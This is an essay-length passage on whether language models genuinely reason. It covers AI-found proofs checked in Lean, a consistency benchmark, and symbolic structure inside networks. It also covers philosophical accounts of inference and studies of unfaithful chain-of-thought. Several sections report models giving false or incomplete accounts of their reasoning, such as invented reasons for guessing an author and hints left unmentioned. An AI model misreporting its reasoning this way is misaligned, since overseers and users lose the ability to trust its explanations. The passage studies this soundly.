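Models have since solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for years. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in the late 2000s. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system found the proof using a non-public Anthropic model.

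Aaronson and Ambainis's conjecture is about polynomials whose n variables are each 0 or 1 and whose values lie between 0 and 1. The influence of a variable is roughly how much the value changes, on average, when that variable flips. In an average of a million variables, each has almost no influence, but the average also hardly varies on random inputs. They conjectured that a low-degree polynomial that varies appreciably must have at least one influential variable, however many variables there are. The proof shows that for degree d, some variable has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶.

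Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains why this matters for computing. If a quantum algorithm looks up T bits of its input, the probability that it answers "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in those bits. An ordinary computer can look up the most influential bit, substitute its value, and repeat until the polynomial is nearly constant. This gives the quantum algorithm's answer for most inputs, using a number of look-ups that is only a power of T. So quantum computers have no exponential advantage on yes-or-no questions about random data.

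Lean, a program that checks each logical step, has certified the proof. Specialists have also worked through it, and four of them have written an exposition. Later that month, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to obtain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, which mathematicians so far understand much less well. In the ironically titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) notes that nobody has yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one have failed.

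A model that proves an open conjecture can't be copying the proof from its training data, so models don't only repeat what they have read. The looser claim that they only recombine it is harder to refute. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On his account, a model combines steps like those it has seen until the result passes a check. He doesn't deny that this works. But if retrieval includes assembling familiar steps into a valid argument that nobody had found, then much of what mathematicians do is also retrieval, and the word no longer distinguishes what models do from reasoning.

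Some of the success may be due to the proof checker. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success and Lean rejects every failure, the chance that 500 independent attempts produce a correct proof is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. A system can therefore be reliable even if its model isn't. The model still has to reach a 1% success rate, which random combinations of steps would never do for a long proof. Aaronson says he doesn't know how much PSI's surrounding software contributed.

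In a July 2026 Quanta Magazine podcast, Melanie Mitchell discussed an earlier AI result on a geometry problem of Paul Erdős. She said that bringing together two unexpected areas of mathematics in a way that works is creative. But she wanted to know how many wrong paths the model had taken and how it recognised the right one. She also pointed out that Deep Blue's chess win over Garry Kasparov did not necessarily mean that machines would advance in other fields.

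The proofs do little to answer Bender and Koller's argument about meaning. Lean checks only the form of a proof, and a program could prove theorems without connecting any word to the thing it refers to, such as a boiler or a coconut. There is also no similar program that could reject a model's bad guesses about an author's mind, such as what a tenant wants.

### Easy questions, many times over

The same generation of models sometimes fails at questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 such questions, in 136 families of four closely related versions. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every version six times without tools. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if they drew four of its six answers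 to each of the four versions in a family.

If a model answers three versions correctly every time and gets the fourth right five times out of six, its single-try accuracy is 23/24, or about 96%. But only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of the six answers to the fourth version leave out the wrong one, so the model's consistency score is 1/3.

| Model | Single try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
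| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

People also make mistakes on these questions. Four people answered the original version of each question, and 90.8% of their answers were right. Someone with that accuracy on each of 16 independent tries would get all 16 right only 21% of the time. Kelly and colleagues did not test people for consistency, so it isn't clear that the models are less consistent than people. They also chose questions that at least one model had failed, which makes the models look worse than a random set of easy questions would.

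A model that lacks an ability should fail all four versions of a question that needs it. But among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the question families with any failure had only one failed version. The failures weren't pure chance either, because different models tended to fail the same version. In one family of spatial problems, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one.

Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, which has little to do with reasoning. Another 8% fit the pattern-matching account better, because the model answered the familiar version of a puzzle and missed a detail the researchers had changed. This kind of error, which Ullman's transparent-bag puzzle exposed in 2023, still occurs.

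Writing more steps helped where the earlier theory predicts it should. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its consistency on mathematical and rule-following tasks rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, while on visual tasks it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. But the written steps didn't always determine the answer. There were 132 failures on simple text procedures, nearly all by small models. In 42 of them, the model derived the correct result step by step but then wrote down a different one.

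### Shortcuts and structure inside the network

A correct conclusion can come from a rule that has nothing to do with logic. *Position*, the paper by Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas on testing base models, describes a mechanism that other researchers found in one such model. The mechanism completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" by listing the names, suppressing the one that appears twice and outputting "Mary". Applied to "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", the same rule suppresses A and B and outputs C, which is valid. But it would also output C after "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", where that conclusion doesn't follow.

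Mitchell suspects that models rely on many such shortcuts. She thinks they may develop gigantic "bags of heuristics" instead of efficient mental models, according to an article reposted by NEPC, an education policy centre in Colorado. In the Quanta Magazine podcast, she compared this to a student who has memorised a textbook solution and can't solve a slightly different problem. She also described an AI system that did well on questions about scientific diagrams. A control experiment showed that it could answer them without seeing the diagrams, using some association between the wording of the questions and the answers.

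The linguist Tom McCoy's research found more order than a bag of shortcuts would suggest. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, start from the problem that adding up a vector for each word gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same total. A network that distinguishes them must record which word has which position. The researchers' hypothesis is that networks do this by pairing each item, or filler, with a role such as subject or object:

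E = W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b.

Here f is the vector for a filler and r is the vector for its role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, and W and b are fitted numbers that transform the result.

They fitted this equation to networks' activations, then replaced the activations with the equation's output. This left behaviour largely unchanged in both small networks that manipulate lists and seven language models. They could also change the model's behaviour by editing the equation's output. For the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the role of describing the subject to that of describing the object, and the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The equation also worked for combinations it had not been fitted to, such as "scientist" as a subject when the fitting examples had it only in other roles.

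McCoy compared this structure to a pointillist painting, in which patterns emerge from the dots when the viewer steps back, according to Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026). *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* gives evidence that, in patterns such as "ga ti ga", some attention heads convert the syllables into abstract variables (A, B, A) and later heads continue the pattern in those variables, whatever the syllables are.

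These studies count against the idea that a model has only a loose record of which words occur together. They don't rule out shortcuts, because a shortcut can also use fillers and roles. A model might correctly represent that the landlord wants the tenant to pay, and still conclude that the tenant must pay just because most sentences with those roles end that way.

### The taking condition and the Tortoise

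Some philosophers think that even a reliable mechanism would not be enough for inference. In *What is inference?* (2014), Paul Boghossian proposes the "taking condition", which says that a person who infers takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion for that reason. He imagines a depressive who thinks of how much suffering there is in the world whenever he thinks that he is having fun. The thought about fun causes the thought about suffering, but he doesn't infer the second from the first. By this standard, "flat" could reliably make a model favour "solicitor" without the model inferring anything.

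An old puzzle makes the condition hard to spell out. In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. With the tenant as the example, the premises could be:

- A: Everyone who pays a landlord for their home rents it.
- B: This person pays a landlord for their home.

The Tortoise won't yet accept Z, that this person rents their home. Achilles gets him to accept C, that if premises A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise writes C down and asks why he should now accept Z. Achilles then needs him to accept D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on forever.

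If taking A and B to support Z is a further belief, it works like C. The thinker then has to infer Z from A, B and that belief, which needs another act of taking. Boghossian tries to avoid this regress by treating inference as following a rule, which need not involve an extra belief. But he finds it hard to explain what following a rule consists in, and considers the possibility that nobody can explain it in simpler terms.

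In Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", Achilles writes in his notebook that the premises imply the conclusion, but the Tortoise still doesn't accept the conclusion. Similarly, a model can write "these facts support the conclusion that the user rents" in its chain of thought, but that sentence is only more text for it to process. Whether the sentence makes the model more likely to draw the conclusion depends on the network.

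People also rarely go through the steps of an argument. Someone who hears a key in the lock concludes at once that their partner is home. Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way, in *Against the Taking Condition* (2016), argue that inference doesn't require a person to take their premises to support their conclusion. Boghossian wants his account to cover quick, everyday inferences, but not the visual system's estimates of distance. If taking requires an explicit thought about support, most human inference doesn't meet the condition. If it requires only that a person would give up the conclusion on learning that the support was bad, researchers can look for the same pattern in a model.

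### The reasons models gave for naming Piper

A model can correctly guess who wrote a text and give plainly wrong reasons for the guess. Kelsey Piper writes in The Argument that the models' reasons for naming her were often "absolute nonsense". One of the texts was her unpublished review of the film *To Be or Not to Be*. Piper is associated with effective altruism, and Claude tried to persuade her that effective altruists famously love the film, which she doesn't think is true. ChatGPT said her college application essay was clearly by someone who would end up explaining complex policy ideas.

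Piper thinks the models respond to tiny habits in her prose and make up a detective's explanation afterwards. One of her readers reached a similar view after a long conversation with Claude, which said it keeps no memory of its "mental state" while it acts and can only construct a plausible account later. But Claude's claim is also a model's report about itself, so by the reader's own argument it deserves little trust. The claim also isn't quite accurate, because a transformer's attention heads can still draw on activations from the earlier text when it writes an explanation. G. and Lindsey found a case in which a model used these activations to detect that someone else had begun its answer. A model may therefore have information about what caused its answer, even if nothing has trained it to report that information.

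A valid mathematical proof supports its theorem regardless of how the model found the proof. Claude's claim about the film couldn't support its answer, even as an after-the-fact argument, because the claim was apparently false. A better explanation might have cited real features of the prose that are more common in Piper's writing than in other people's. Those features would have justified naming Piper, though Claude might still have reached the name in some other way.

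### Checking reports against known causes

Researchers can test a model's stated reasons if they have planted the real cause of its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

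The experiment resembles what happens when a model infers something about its user. Zhong and colleagues inserted a name, and the answers changed even though the reasoning almost never mentioned the user. A tenant who read that reasoning would find a complete argument about housing law and no sign that their identity had affected the advice.

In the same research that showed Claude planning rhymes, Anthropic found another mismatch between a model's explanation and its method. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one pathway in the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as schools teach. It had evidently learned the explanation from people's writing and the method from the training task.

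*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) describes several ways a chain of thought can mislead. In one example, the model writes that 6 and 5 are the two smallest primes but still answers "Yes", because it says yes to any question about prime numbers. A model may also make an error in one step and correct it later without mentioning the correction, so the correct value came from computation that the text doesn't show.

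Other experiments changed the written reasoning to see how it affects the answers. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the written steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct chains with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. In the same essay, Mitchell accepts that the chains improve results, but says that the text "isn't necessarily faithful" to what happens inside the model and that much of it can be removed.

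A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment in 2025 with hints too complicated to use without working something out. The models' written reasoning almost always showed that they were using the hint. A chain of thought may therefore record a long calculation fairly accurately but be a poor guide to quick impressions, such as recognising someone's style.

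Written reasoning seems to matter more for some authorship guesses than for others. In tests by Desai and colleagues, extra reasoning helped Fable identify Reddit users who were only slightly familiar to it, so the written steps probably contributed to those guesses. It made little difference for very familiar users. Piper's writing is evidently very familiar to Claude, and the stated reasons in such cases may have nothing to do with the answer.

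### People who give false reasons

Psychologists had used much the same design on people. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right, and 12% chose the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

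Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published a more striking case in 2005. Participants saw two photographs of faces and chose the more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used a conjuring trick to hand them the one they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, many explained a choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, though the woman he had chosen wore none.

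These results weaken the argument that Claude's false reasons show it didn't infer Piper's authorship. By the same argument, people would infer nothing whenever they misreport their reasons. The results don't make a model's explanations any more accurate, though. One difference between people and models is that people can often report accurately when they have followed explicit steps, such as a sum on paper. Another is that a friend can usually check a person's explanation against that person's past choices and habits, while a chatbot's user may have only the one reply.

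### Inference without access to its grounds

Claude correctly identified Piper from evidence in the text, but its account of that evidence was wrong. Similarly, a person can recognise a friend's voice on the telephone after one word without knowing which features identified it. The voice is evidence, and a different voice would have led to a different name, although most people would say that they recognised the friend rather than inferred who was calling.

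In the probabilistic sense, this is inference, because the name depends on how likely different people are to have written the text, and the false explanation is a separate failure. Under Boghossian's condition, naming the author is probably not inference. Claude cited the film's supposed popularity as support, but that doesn't seem to have produced the name, and Claude didn't cite whatever did. A defender of Claude could say that the network treats Piper's habits of style as support without putting this into words. That would count as inference only if a thinker can take something as support without having any thought it could express, and Boghossian's opponents and allies disagree about whether this is possible.

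The version of the condition about what would make someone give up a conclusion can be tested. A researcher could tell Claude that effective altruists have no special liking for the film and ask again, in a new conversation, who wrote the review. If Claude still named Piper with the same confidence, the stated reason wasn't supporting the answer. The researcher could then rewrite the review in another style without changing its opinions. If Claude no longer named Piper, style was part of the real basis for its answer. The study by Desai and colleagues came close to this second step, and the models identified who wrote the reviews much less often when the reviews had been rewritten.

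The same two changes would work on the tenant's message. If a model says it took the tenant to be British because of the complaint about a landlord, a researcher can replace "flat" with "apartment" and leave the complaint unchanged. If the model then switched to American law, the word would have mattered and the stated reason would be at best incomplete.
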